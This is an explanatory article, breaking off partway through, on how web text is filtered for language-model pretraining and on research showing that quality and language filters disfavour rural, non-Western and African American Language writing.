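# Conflicts between accuracy, diversity, representativeness and objectivity in choosing pretraining data

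## How pretraining data is filtered and what the four criteria mean

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a large language model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents (a corpus), mostly taken from the public web. Image models go through a similar stage, in which they learn to match pictures with captions. Developers then turn the pretrained model into an assistant with particular behaviour through further stages of training, called post-training. Before pretraining, developers run the text they collect through a series of filters, and a strict pipeline removes about 98% of it.

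Developers usually say they filter for quality, but the word covers several aims. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) notes that "high-quality" has no settled meaning for pretraining data. In practice it tends to mean text written and edited by people, such as Wikipedia, books and journal articles. But someone who wants better data may want documents whose statements are true (accuracy), a wide spread of topics, languages and views (diversity), a corpus whose make-up matches that of some population (representativeness), or freedom from slant (objectivity). A filter that serves one of these aims often damages another, and how much depends on details such as what the filter counts and how strict the cutoff is.

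### From web page to corpus

Most open pretraining corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that goes back to 2008. It grows every month, and Common Crawl counted 2.2 billion pages, or 382 tebibytes of uncompressed content, in its November 2026 crawl. The raw files are web code, full of menus, buttons and cookie notices, so the first step is to extract the readable text. Common Crawl supplies a ready-made text version, which several well-known corpora use. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared it with two dedicated extraction programs by training a small model on each version. Each model's score was its average on 22 benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions), rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfection 100. The model trained on the ready-made text scored 20.7, and the other two scored 24.1 and 24.5. The choice of extraction method therefore made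 a large difference, even though it involves no judgement about which pages are good. The developers of a Turkish model avoided the ready-made text because it contains leftover menus and boilerplate (*MoganBert-TR*, 2026).

The next step is language identification. A small classifier, usually one from the fastText library, uses short runs of characters to estimate the probability that a page is in the language the developers want. It processes about a thousand documents a second on one processor core. The developers then keep only pages that score above a threshold. C4, an English corpus from 2020, used a different classifier and a threshold of 0.99. Later teams have used 0.65 or 0.5 with fastText, and even a threshold of 0.5 removed 61.7% of the web pages collected for the Dolma corpus. Setting the threshold already means choosing between criteria. A high threshold keeps out stray foreign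 text, while Albalak and colleagues point out that a lower one reduces the classifier's bias against dialects that minority groups speak.

Rule-based cleaning removes pages using simple counts that don't depend on the meaning of the text. Typical rules drop pages that have fewer than 50 or more than 100,000 words, have a repeated line that makes up over 30% of the text, or have more than one "#" for every ten words. Another rule requires at least two occurrences of common English words such as "the" and "of". These rules are fast and remove a lot of junk, but they also remove good text that shares a surface feature with junk. For example, a rule against lines of uniform length, which makes sense for computer code, would remove a good deal of poetry.

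Deduplication removes copies, which are common on the web. Exact copies are easy to find, but near-copies need a method such as MinHash, which splits each document into overlapping fragments of, say, 13 words. The similarity of two documents is the number of fragments they share divided by the number of different fragments in the two together. Comparing every pair this way would take too long, so MinHash passes each document's fragments through several hundred scrambling functions and keeps only the smallest output of each function. The proportion of functions that give two documents the same smallest output is a good estimate of their similarity. DeepMind used 450 such functions for its 2021 language model Gopher and, where the similarity of two documents passed 0.8, dropped one of them at random.

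Toxicity filters are meant to remove pornography, insults and hate. Those that need the least computation check the web address or remove any page containing a word on a blocklist. Others use a toxicity classifier, a model that scores text for abuse, which takes more computation. Blocklists can remove too much. "The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM", a 2023 paper whose cleaning rules many later teams copied, warns that the word list used to filter the C4 corpus often removes legal and medical pages.

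Next, a small model called a quality classifier scores each surviving document by its similarity to examples the developers have picked as good, so that they can drop the low scorers. The last step is mixing, in which developers decide what share of the corpus each source gets. The Pile, an early open corpus, was 24% web text, 9% Wikipedia, 4% code from GitHub and so on. Raising one source's share leaves less for the others. Adding edited sources doesn't always help. When Li and colleagues mixed Wikipedia, books and similar material into RefinedWeb's text, the average benchmark score rose from 25.1 to 26.5, but when they did the same with DCLM-Baseline, their own strictly filtered corpus, it fell from 31.1 to 29.9.

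In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) measured how much these steps remove from one random sample of Common Crawl, as part of an experiment on whether filters are necessary. The sample held about 670 million tokens (a token is the unit of text a model reads, about three quarters of an English word). On its own, the English filter left 28.2% of the tokens, a repetition filter 45.3%, and the common-word rule 50.4%. All the RefinedWeb rules together left 13%. Deduplication and a quality classifier, which complete the recipe for DCLM-Baseline, reduced that to 2.1% of the original sample.

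The three filters remove many of the same pages. A page in Russian, for example, fails both the English filter and the common-word rule. If the filters caught unrelated pages, running all three would leave 28.2% of 45.3% of 50.4%, which is 6.4%. The RefinedWeb rules include those three and others, yet they left twice that. The amount that any one step appears to remove therefore depends on what ran before it, which makes it harder to tell which filter excluded a group's writing. *Olmo 3* (2025), the paper on a recent open model, describes nearly the same recipe, but with the English filter moved to the end of the rule-based stage because it is the slowest part. In that order, the other rules removed 76% of the pool and the English filter only 2.5% more.

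The 2.1% figure is probably also a little high. DCLM-Baseline keeps 3.8 trillion of the full pool's 240 trillion tokens, or 1.6%, and a small random sample will contain few of the duplicates found in the whole archive.

Teams also vary the order and skip steps. The Turkish developers deduplicated last, after running their quality classifier. For its Nemotron-CC corpus, Nvidia stopped applying the rule-based filters to text that its classifiers had already selected. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) cites this as a case where dropping filters yielded more data without reducing performance.

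### What a quality classifier measures

Developers train a quality classifier on two sets of documents. The positive examples come from a reference corpus they regard as good, such as Wikipedia, books or a question-and-answer forum. The negative examples are usually a random sample of web pages, including some decent ones. Li and colleagues used about 400,000 documents, half from each set. The classifier learns which features distinguish the two sets, then gives every page in the pool a score between 0 and 1. The developers choose a threshold, such as the score that only the top tenth of pages reach, and drop every page below it.

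The score has an exact meaning, at least for an ideal classifier. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, write it as

score(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where p_ref(x) is the probability of finding document x in the reference corpus and p_web(x) is the probability of finding it on the ordinary web. Ranking pages by this score is the same as ranking them by the ratio of the two probabilities. Suppose that short biographies make up 2% of the reference corpus and 1% of the web. The ratio is 2 and the score 0.67. Chemistry lecture notes make up 0.5% of the reference corpus but only 0.05% of the web, so their ratio is 10 and their score 0.91. The lecture notes rank higher, even though the reference corpus contains four times as many biographies. A page does well if it resembles the reference corpus and is also unlike most of the web. Truth does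 not enter into the formula anywhere.

Nait Saada and colleagues trained models on text that a classifier had filtered with increasing strictness. Scores on a benchmark of school science questions generally rose as the filtering became stricter. Yet with some reference corpora, the models trained on the most strictly filtered text were worse at predicting the reference corpus itself than a model trained on the unfiltered pool, because the filter had favoured the part of the reference corpus least like the web. They conclude that the quality such a classifier detects is close to similarity of style or subject.

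Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested the role of style more directly. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia articles, with instructions to preserve the information and change only the presentation. They then scored both versions with three commonly used classifiers that rate pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The rewritten pages scored higher with all three. With the best known, FineWeb-Edu's, the mean rose from 1.19 to 1.49. At a pass mark of 3, between 5% and a little over 7% of the pages, depending on the classifier, moved from rejected to accepted. An automatic rewrite adds no facts and probably introduces a few errors, so the higher scores were not due to greater accuracy. They are not simply mistakes either, because clearer organisation has some value to readers.

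Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023) write in *Language Models* that the quality these filters select for does not correspond, for example, to winning a Pulitzer Prize or telling the truth. In their view, what counts as better training data is a question of values.

The choice of positive examples therefore matters a great deal. Li and colleagues changed the examples while keeping the method and the top-tenth cutoff fixed, and the resulting models' average benchmark scores ranged from 34.7 to 41.0. They also found that human judgments of quality were of limited use for picking out text that makes a model better, which suggests that the text that improves benchmark performance is not the same as the text a careful reader would call good. No reference corpus contains every kind of good writing, so some developers also keep a random selection of low-scoring text.

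### The four criteria

Researchers divided data quality into several dimensions long before language models. In *Beyond accuracy*, Wang and Strong (1996) surveyed business-school graduates who used data in their jobs. The 355 respondents rated 118 attributes, which the researchers reduced to twenty dimensions and later to fifteen. Accuracy and objectivity were separate dimensions, grouped with believability and reputation. Variety of data sources was among the twenty, but the researchers dropped it because it ranked low in importance and the people who sorted the dimensions into categories could not agree where it belonged. Representativeness was not on the list. These omissions seem reasonable for a bank's credit records, because Wang and Strong defined quality as fitness for use, and a person who consults a database has a use in mind. Developers who pretrain a general model are preparing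 for uses and users that they cannot list, so variety and representativeness matter to them in a way they did not to an analyst in 1996.

Accuracy is the degree to which the statements in the documents are true. The obvious way to measure it is to check the factual claims in a random sample of documents against reliable sources and report the share that are correct, but nobody can do this for trillions of tokens. In *CORTEX*, Gan, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead had several large language models grade a sample of pages on a rubric that included factual accuracy, then trained a much smaller model to imitate the grades. These grades are model judgments rather than checks against sources, but most pipelines have less than this. According to Gan and colleagues, the pipelines behind C4 and DCLM-Baseline do not assess factual accuracy at all, and those behind FineWeb (another large open web corpus)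 and Nemotron-CC do so only partly. They were promoting a rival method, but their assessment fits the way those filters work.

Diversity is the spread of topics, styles, languages and views in a corpus. One measure is the effective number of groups, 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …), where each p is one group's share of the documents. Ten dialects with equal shares give an effective number of 10, but if one dialect has 91% of the documents and the other nine have 1% each, the effective number is about 1.2.

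Representativeness is how closely the shares of groups or views in a corpus match their shares in a specified population. The mismatch can be measured as half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares, which is the fraction of documents someone would have to replace to get a perfect match.

Diversity and representativeness can conflict, although people often treat them as the same thing. Suppose 91% of a country's inhabitants speak one dialect and nine other dialects have 1% each. A corpus with those same shares has a mismatch of zero and an effective number of 1.2, so it is perfectly representative but hardly diverse. A corpus that gives each dialect a tenth is as diverse as ten dialects allow, but its mismatch is 81%, and it probably doesn't match any other country either. The population also has to be specified, because a corpus that matches one possible population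 (everyone who speaks the language, everyone who publishes on the web, or everyone who will use the model) will generally not match the others.

Albalak and colleagues draw a related distinction between filters that make the corpus resemble a target and filters that diversify it by removing redundancy. They classify deduplication as the only step in the usual pipeline that purely diversifies. Language filters, cleaning rules, toxicity filters and quality classifiers all make the corpus resemble a target, and mixing can do either. The target is something like "English" or "text that looks edited", and is hardly ever a population in the statistical sense.

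Objectivity means freedom from slant, either in the documents or in the rule that selects them. A complete archive of every party's election manifestos contains slanted documents, but the rule that selected them is even-handed. A rule that selects only articles about one party's scandals is slanted, even if each article is written neutrally. Researchers can measure slant in documents by asking raters with opposing views to mark slanted passages, then counting the passages that both sides mark. They can measure slant in the rule by running the filter on pairs of documents that match in topic, length and accuracy but have opposing viewpoints, then comparing the share of each side's documents that it keeps.

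### How strictness multiplies a small bias

A filter can change how well a dataset meets these criteria without anyone intending it. In a made-up example, group A wrote 900,000 of the one million documents in a pool, and group B wrote the other 100,000. The two groups' documents are equally accurate. A quality classifier gives each group normally distributed scores with the same spread, but B's average is half a standard deviation lower, perhaps because B's style is rarer in the reference corpus. The difference is modest enough that about 31% of B's documents still score above A's average.

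| Share of the pool kept | A's documents kept | B's documents kept | B's share of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Top half | 51.9% | 32.6% | 6.5% |
| Top tenth | 10.7% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| Top hundredth | 1.08% | 0.26% | 2.6% |

When developers keep the top tenth, B's share of the corpus falls from 10% to about 4%. When they keep the top hundredth, it falls to about 2.6%, and only about 260 of B's 100,000 documents remain. The classifier is equally biased in the second and last rows of the table. B's share falls between them because the threshold moves further into the tail, where B's documents thin out faster than A's. For two normal curves half a standard deviation apart, the ratio of B's documents to A's is multiplied by about 0.61 (e to the power of −½) with each further standard deviation of score.

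If the score is unrelated to accuracy within each group, the documents this filter keeps are, on average, as accurate as the pool they came from, and the developers gain only a more uniform style. If the score does track accuracy to some extent, the filter makes the data more accurate but reduces B's share, and the developers have to decide whether the gain justifies the loss.

Real scores do not follow exact normal curves, and with a heavier tail, the loss can level off as the cut gets stricter instead of growing. The shift of half a standard deviation is also an assumption, which only measurements on real groups and filters can replace. In the made-up case, adding half a standard deviation to each of B's scores would cancel the effect completely. To do that with web pages, developers would have to know who wrote them and be confident that the gap in scores reflects only style.

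## The GPT-3 quality classifier and whose writing it prefers

The gap between groups A and B in that example is invented, but researchers have measured real ones. The best-known measurement concerns the quality classifier that OpenAI built in 2020 to choose web pages for its language model GPT-3. OpenAI described the classifier in enough detail that some developers copied it to filter their own corpora, and a group of researchers copied it to find out whose writing scored well.

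### How the filter works

OpenAI wanted Common Crawl for its size, but *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that unfiltered or lightly filtered versions of the archive tended to be of lower quality than curated datasets. OpenAI's curated sources were English Wikipedia, two collections of books, and an expanded version of WebText, a set of pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. These sources held only about 89 billion tokens in total, and the training run needed 300 billion. So the researchers used curated text as an example of what to look for in Common Crawl.

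The filter is a logistic regression classifier, trained with pages from WebText, Wikipedia and web books as positive examples and unfiltered Common Crawl pages as negative examples. Each word has a weight, and the program adds up the weights of the words on a page and converts the total into a score. The score depends only on which words appear and how often, so a false sentence and its correction get similar scores because they usually share most of their words.

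Many quality filters have a fixed cutoff, but OpenAI added an element of chance. For each page, the program drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, in which small values are common and large ones rare, and kept the page if that number was greater than 1 minus the page's score. With the setting OpenAI chose (α = 9), the chance of survival works out as

chance of keeping a page = 1 / (2 − score)⁹

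The filter always keeps a page with a score of 1. The chance of keeping a page falls to 42% at a score of 0.9, 2.6% at 0.5, and 0.2%, or one in 512, at 0. The designers wanted mostly high-scoring pages, plus a few unlike the reference corpus. They reported that the filter helped the model predict a range of other text samples better, as measured by lower loss. In all, filtering reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes.

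The curated sources set the standard for filtering web pages, and they also made up about 40% of GPT-3's training mix, despite having less than a fifth of the available tokens. Training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of the filtered web text. If the writers of these curated sources were an unusual group, the filter added to an imbalance already in the mix.

*The Pile* (2021), the paper on the early open corpus of that name, describes a close copy of this filter. Its developers used only Reddit-linked pages as positive examples and set α to 3, which kept 24% of pages. They chose 3 over the stricter setting of 9, which would have kept 6%, because it gave them the amount of text they needed.

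### Scores for student newspapers

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, first examined who writes the reference corpora. Most Wikipedia editors are men, and few live in rural areas. In an open copy of WebText, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents, and the largest contributors were British and American news organisations such as the BBC and the Guardian. As of 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were male. A classifier trained to select similar text could easily favour the same sorts of writers.

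To test this, the researchers rebuilt the filter. They used 80 million words each from Wikipedia, a books collection and the open copy of WebText as positive examples, and 240 million words from Common Crawl as negative examples. On text held back from training, the classifier labelled 91.7% of documents correctly. Its F1 score, which combines the share of documents labelled positive that were positive with the share of all positive documents it found, was 90.4%. The rebuilt filter therefore performs the task OpenAI described. However, OpenAI did not release its data or say where its books came from, so the original filter might have scored individual pages differently.

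They also needed texts of known origin, which are rare on the web. They collected 910,000 articles published between 2010 and 2019 by the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools, with at least one school in every state. The writers are all roughly the same age and write for the same sort of publication. The collection also contains almost no spam or pornography, so differences in score within it are weak evidence of how well the filter removes junk.

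An article's subject had a large effect on its score. In a regression on 10,000 opinion pieces, which estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others fixed, articles entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than articles about food. Articles about sport scored 25 points higher than those about food, and articles about music 11 points higher, while pieces about Christmas, dresses and holidays scored 6 points lower. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9. Together these features explained about a third of the variation in scores. One news article, on Nike's choice of the football player Colin Kaepernick for an advertising campaign, scored 0.99. A cheerful profile of a graduating student, with advice to younger pupils about coffee and homework, scored 0.001.

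The researchers then averaged the scores for each school and compared them with census and education statistics for 968 schools. They ran the regression three times, once with their main set of variables, once with the racial make-up of the school added, and once with the county's Republican vote share in 2016 added instead. The table gives the change in a school's average score, in percentage points. An asterisk marks results that are not significantly different from zero at the 5% level.

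| Difference between schools | Main version | With racial make-up | With Republican vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| County entirely rural rather than entirely urban | −6.9 | −7.3 | −2.1* |
| All local adults have degrees rather than none | +5.9 | +4.9 | +6.7 |
| Local home values twice as high | +1.0 | +0.7* | +0.3* |
| Twice as many students | +0.6 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| Public rather than private | +1.5 | +2.0 | +1.7 |

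The results for education and school size hold in all three versions of the regression, but the result for home values does not, so the claim that the filter favours wealthy areas is the weakest of the main findings. Public schools also score slightly higher than private ones, which is hard to explain by wealth alone. The effect of living in a rural county disappears when vote share is added, because rural counties mostly vote Republican and the regression can't separate the two. Gururangan and colleagues prefer the version without vote share because they think wealth and geography explain differences in student writing better than parents' politics does. That is plausible, but the data don't show whether it is true.

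Each effect is small by itself, but they add up. Suppose one public school has 2,000 students and is in a fully urban county, where 60% of local adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000. Another has 250 students and is in a county that is 80% rural, where 15% of local adults have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000. If the schools are otherwise alike, the main version predicts a gap of 13 points between their scores. Under OpenAI's rule, an article that scores 0.38 is twice as likely to be kept as one that scores 0.25. This ratio is only a rough guide to how much more of one school's newspaper would be kept, because articles from the same school can score very differently.

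All the variables together explain just 14% of the variation between schools. Rural papers score lower, so the filter would remove more of their work. But the regression leaves out subject matter, so it doesn't show whether they score lower because they print more announcements and honour rolls or because their students write in a different style.

The sample also includes only schools that used one website template and kept an online archive, which probably excludes the poorest schools and some of the richest. The demographic figures describe a neighbourhood or school, not the student who wrote the article, and teachers may have edited some of the pieces. The pattern could be different on social media or among adults.

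### The score against other measures of quality

The classifier does not appear to favor factually reliable news, so greater accuracy does not seem to justify its disadvantage to rural students. Gururangan and colleagues compared its scores for about 9,900 articles from news outlets that a media-rating site considers factually reliable and 7,700 from outlets the site considers unreliable. The two sets of scores had nearly the same distribution (p = 0.085). With samples this large, the test would have detected a gap of just over two percentage points between the cumulative distributions, so any real difference must be small. The classifier gave a score of 0.93 to an article claiming that the German government was starving unvaccinated people to death.

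This test is fairly imprecise because the reliability ratings apply to whole outlets, and an unreliable outlet can publish plenty of true stories. Still, one would expect this result from a score that depends on word counts, because both kinds of outlet write about politics in the third person and use many of the same words.

Essay grades were not much better at predicting the score. The researchers ran the filter on 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. The correlation with the examiners' grades was 0.12, so the grade accounts for between 1% and 2% of the variation in the filter's score. The essay question mattered far more, and a developer who applied this filter to the exams would mostly be selecting essays by question. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are averaged 0.74, while those on whether it is best to travel in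 a group with a guide averaged 0.05. The travel question tends to draw out personal stories.

A comparison with literary prizes gave a similar result. Among Pulitzer-winning works, non-fiction and novels scored well, but poetry and plays scored poorly, below even self-published fan fiction. The researchers point out that none of these measures is neutral either, since white authors have received 84% of Pulitzer Prizes since 1918.

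For news writing, then, this filter makes the corpus less representative without making it more accurate. It could still improve accuracy across the whole web by removing spam and machine-generated nonsense, which contain many false statements, but Gururangan and colleagues did not measure that.

### Ten filters and ten million websites

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied a much broader group than American teenagers. They found 10.3 million websites in Common Crawl with an "about" page, on which the owners describe themselves. From these descriptions they worked out each site's subject, whether it belonged to a person or an organisation, the person's occupation or other role, if any, and, for 6.5 million sites, the country. They then ran ten filters on another page chosen at random from each site.

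Four of the ten filters were quality classifiers with different reference corpora, including the copy of GPT-3's. A fifth scored pages by how well a simple language model of Wikipedia could predict them. The sixth was the set of rules that DeepMind used for Gopher, and the remaining four were language identification programs. For filters that give a score, the researchers examined the effects of keeping only the top tenth of pages and of discarding only the bottom tenth. If the scores were unrelated to who owned the pages, about 10% of every group's pages would fall into each tenth. The table shows some of the occupations and roles whose shares were furthest from that figure.

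| Reference corpus | Share of pages in the top tenth | Share of pages in the bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages (GPT-3) | Correspondents 38%, game developers 37% | Home inspectors 33%, realtors 24% |
| Reddit-linked pages only | Game developers 43%, game designers 39% | Home inspectors 31%, realtors 26% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Correspondents 32%, mayors 30% | Quilters 25%, home inspectors 24% |
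| Wikipedia only | Laureates 35%, sopranos 33% | Wedding planners 21%, home inspectors 20% |

The favoured occupations closely match the subjects common in the reference corpus. Reddit users link to a lot of writing about software and games, and Wikipedia has many articles about classical music. In a regression that included subject, region, page length and type of owner, subject had the largest effects on the GPT-3 copy's score. Lucy and colleagues conclude that these quality filters may in practice select for subject. Because people in different jobs write about different things, a filter that selects for subject also favours some occupations over others.

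Pages by people in more prestigious occupations tended to score higher on all five filters that compare pages with a reference corpus, but the correlations were weak (0.17 to 0.23). The prestige ratings come from US surveys, so they may not fit other countries. Salary had no clear relationship with the GPT-3 copy's score. A country's economic output did not predict its scores on any filter once the researchers excluded China, which is both very large and often filtered.

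The copy of the GPT-3 filter put 15% of individuals' pages in the top tenth, but only 8% of organisations' pages. The researchers had expected organisations to do better because they can afford editors, but many of them were businesses whose pages were short and repetitive. So the filter doesn't generally favour institutions over ordinary people, and a blogger who writes at length about film could do very well.

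Language identification produced the clearest regional differences. Every page in the sample had already scored above 0.5 for English on the fastText classifier, yet one of the other programs, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Subject matter explains part of the gap, since 29% of the Eastern Asian sites belonged to one low-scoring category about industrial equipment. But sites from Asia still had the lowest scores on all four programs after the researchers controlled for subject and length.

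They examined the paragraphs that the programs had labelled as non-English and found two explanations. Some paragraphs were in English but full of names of products, people and places from outside the English-speaking world. Others really were in another language, because the page included a translation or its author switched languages. Developers usually score a whole page at once, so they can end up discarding a Chinese company's English text because the same page repeats it in Chinese. Scoring each paragraph separately would probably save much of that English, but it would take more computation and leave some pages with missing paragraphs.

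The study doesn't show a similar loss for Africa as a whole. African sites were the baseline for the regional comparison, and Asian sites scored below them on all four language programs. The Gopher rules removed slightly more pages from Northern Africa (29%) than from Northern Europe (26%), but those rules measure features such as length and repetition. The sample excluded English that scored below the initial threshold of 0.5, so the true losses may be larger for both continents.

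The sample also relies on self-description, so it covers only people and organisations with a website and an "about" page. The researchers did not try to identify race or gender, because few owners state them and guessing would introduce errors. They tested each filter alone, whereas developers run several in sequence.

### Language ideology and the case for filtering

Gururangan and colleagues interpret their results using the sociolinguistic concept of a language ideology, which is a set of beliefs, often unspoken, about how people should use language and whose way of using it is best. For example, someone who thinks a rural accent sounds ignorant holds a language ideology. In their view, a developer who treats Wikipedia and newspapers as the standard for good text holds one too, even if the developer picked those sources only because they were easy to get.

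From this they argue that there is no truly general-purpose corpus. Nobody can randomly sample everything people write, so every corpus reflects someone's idea of which text is worth having. That should depend on the use. A model that drafts contracts needs formal prose, while one that helps a school counsellor read messages from teenagers needs the kind of writing that scored 0.001. The researchers want developers to document their selection criteria, examine what they exclude, and collect more text from groups that the usual sources leave out.

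The filters do remove a lot of junk. Common Crawl deliberately does not curate its archive (Mozilla Foundation, 2024), and Gururangan and colleagues themselves list repeated privacy policies, computer code, pornography and hate speech among its contents. Some of the losses in the *AboutMe* data also look harmless. Among the fashion and online shopping pages that Lucy and colleagues read, those with low English scores were often lists of product names and specifications, from which a language model probably learns little.

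This is a good argument for filtering, but a much weaker one for using resemblance to Wikipedia as the test. *QuRating*, a 2024 paper on a rival method, trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on different selections from a corpus that earlier filters had already cleaned. Models trained on a random selection had an average benchmark score of 44.9, higher than those trained on text chosen for its resemblance to Wikipedia (42.9) or books (43.8).

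Gao (2021) had already found, in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, that filtering too strictly with a GPT-3-style classifier lowered models' performance on a wide range of tasks. The models were trained on equal amounts of text, filtered with different degrees of strictness. He suggests that the classifier's score only approximates how useful a text is, so mild filtering removes pages that are bad by any standard, but stricter filtering increasingly selects for whatever else the score measures.

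Other methods remove junk but discard less of the surrounding text. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) describes one in which a language model judges a page line by line, so a good article can be kept even if the menu or advertising around it is removed. Someone still has to decide which lines are bad, but judging a cookie notice useless depends far less on a view about language than judging a student's profile of a friend useless. The claim that every filter involves a language ideology can hide how much filters differ in their reliance on such views.

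### Tests on newer filters

Newer filters often use a large language model's judgments instead of a reference corpus. In *QuRating* (2024), GPT-3.5 compared pairs of texts on writing style, factual content, educational value and the expertise needed to understand them, and a smaller model learned from these comparisons to score texts on each quality. The researchers then repeated the test from *AboutMe*, selecting 10% of its web pages with each of the four scores.

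The results were slightly more balanced than those of the older filters, but the same patterns remained. Selecting for expertise kept 22% of pages by postdoctoral fellows and 6% of pages by quilters and by women who called themselves "mommy". The scores for facts or expertise also disfavored several other roles conventionally associated with women, such as manicurist and beauty therapist. Selecting for writing style kept 12% of pages from Western Europe and 8% from Eastern Asia.

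These figures come from random sampling in which higher-scoring pages were more likely to be chosen but low-scoring ones could still get in, much as in OpenAI's original filter. When the researchers took only the top tenth of pages, the imbalances became far larger, and the models were no better. With the score for educational value, both methods gave an average benchmark result of 46.7, but the model trained on the sampled pages was much better at predicting ordinary text, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 8.91 against 10.59. In this case developers could reduce the harm to representativeness without lowering the average benchmark score, although the models were small.

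Several audits from 2025 and 2026 examine newer filters from other angles. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, whose Wikipedia-style rewrites raised pages' scores, repeated the experiment with FineWeb-Edu's classifier in 26 subject areas, and the rewrites scored higher on average in every one. Science pages had some of the highest scores even before rewriting, so the usual cutoffs overrepresent such subjects in the corpus. They did not relate the scores to writers' backgrounds. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) covers four pretraining filters, but groups text by the identities it mentions rather than by who wrote it. *Data Caricatures* (2025) comes closer to the question of authorship by testing 16 filters on African American Language, the variety of English that many African Americans use. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a survey,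 still cites the study of school newspapers for evidence on whom quality filters favour.

The same problem can arise in other languages. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a corpus of Somali web pages, scores pages by how many of their five-character sequences also occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. It acknowledges that this lowers the scores of news stories with many Somali names. The filter penalises local news, such as a report about a town council, because it contains many names that an encyclopedia would not include.

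Borrowing a standard from another language does not always have this effect. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that classifiers derived from English ones performed as well as those built for many languages from the start, without adding a bias towards English. The scores did shift for languages missing from the training data, so a developer who applied one cutoff to all languages could keep a larger share of one than of another, even if the pages were equally good.

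## African American Language in twelve training corpora

The studies of school newspapers and "about" pages compared writers by place, education and occupation. The most detailed evidence on dialect concerns African American Language (AAL), which many studies call African American English. Not all African Americans speak it, and some other people do. AAL has its own grammar. For example, "he be driving" means that he drives regularly, not that he is driving at the moment. Linguists call this the habitual "be". Speakers can also drop the copula, the verb that links a subject to its description, as in "he at home". White Mainstream English (WME), the variety associated with white Americans and with most edited text, has no habitual "be" and normally keeps the copula. A filter whose examples of good writing are all in WME may therefore give AAL a low score.

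### How much AAL the corpora contain

For *Data Caricatures*, researchers at Columbia University and three other US universities searched 12 open corpora, mostly in English, for AAL. They used a 2016 classifier trained on 60 million geolocated tweets and census figures on race and ethnicity. From the words in a document, it estimates the probability of four categories: AAL, Hispanic-aligned English, white-aligned English and everything else. The researchers counted a document as AAL if that category was the most likely. Four of the corpora have more than three billion documents each, so the researchers searched a 250-gigabyte sample of each. C4 appears twice in the table, with and without its blocklist.

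| Corpus | Documents labelled AAL |
|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| Olmo-mix | 0.02% |
| OpenWebText | 0.03% |
| Dolmino-mix | 0.03% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| The Pile | 0.08% |
| C4 without its blocklist | 0.11% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |

FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only pages that a classifier rates as educational, has the lowest share of African American Language. RedPajama-v2, which its developers filtered lightly and released so that others could try their own filters, has the highest. Most comparisons between rows mix the effects of filters and sources, but FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb, and its share is about 30 times smaller than FineWeb's. The figure for RedPajama-v2 is rough. Its 99% confidence interval runs from 0.09% to 0.27%, and the raw counts published beside it give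 0.39%.

All of these shares are tiny compared with the Black share of the US population, which is roughly an eighth, but that is too high a standard. Many African Americans don't speak AAL, those who do often write in WME, and the corpora also contain English from outside the US. A corpus that matched what people publish would contain less AAL than one that matched what they say at home, and the study doesn't estimate how much AAL either would contain.

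Developers also have little reason to notice the loss, because they mostly choose filters by benchmark scores. The usual benchmarks come from sources such as academic exams and video captions, which are unlikely to contain AAL, so a filter could remove all the AAL in a corpus without lowering the score.

The classifier makes many mistakes. Three AAL speakers with a background in linguistics or language technology read 1,054 texts from C4 that it had labelled as AAL. They found AAL features in 45% of the texts to which it gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those to which it gave a probability above 0.9. Many of the texts without AAL features were lists of search terms and names of musicians such as Lil Wayne, and one was in Hawaiian Creole. The lists contain words that are common in AAL tweets, but no grammar.

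Weighted by the number of C4 documents in each range, those checks suggest that about 42% of the documents labelled as AAL with a probability above 0.5 really contain it. Almost four fifths of the C4 documents counted as AAL scored lower, because AAL only had to be the most likely of four categories. The annotators didn't read any of these lower-scoring documents or look for AAL that the classifier had missed, so the true share could be higher or lower than the table suggests. The errors also complicate the comparison between FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, because a filter that removes keyword spam will appear to remove AAL if the classifier has mistaken the spam for AAL.

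### Sixteen filters and an old blocklist

The researchers next tested 16 automatic filters, including a language identifier, a toxicity classifier, the quality classifiers behind DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu, a copy of the one used for The Pile, and several that rely on a large language model's ratings. The test texts came from RedPajama-v2. The 2016 classifier rated half of them as very probably AAL and the other half as very probably white-aligned. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the AAL texts lower scores on average, which makes those filters more likely to remove them.

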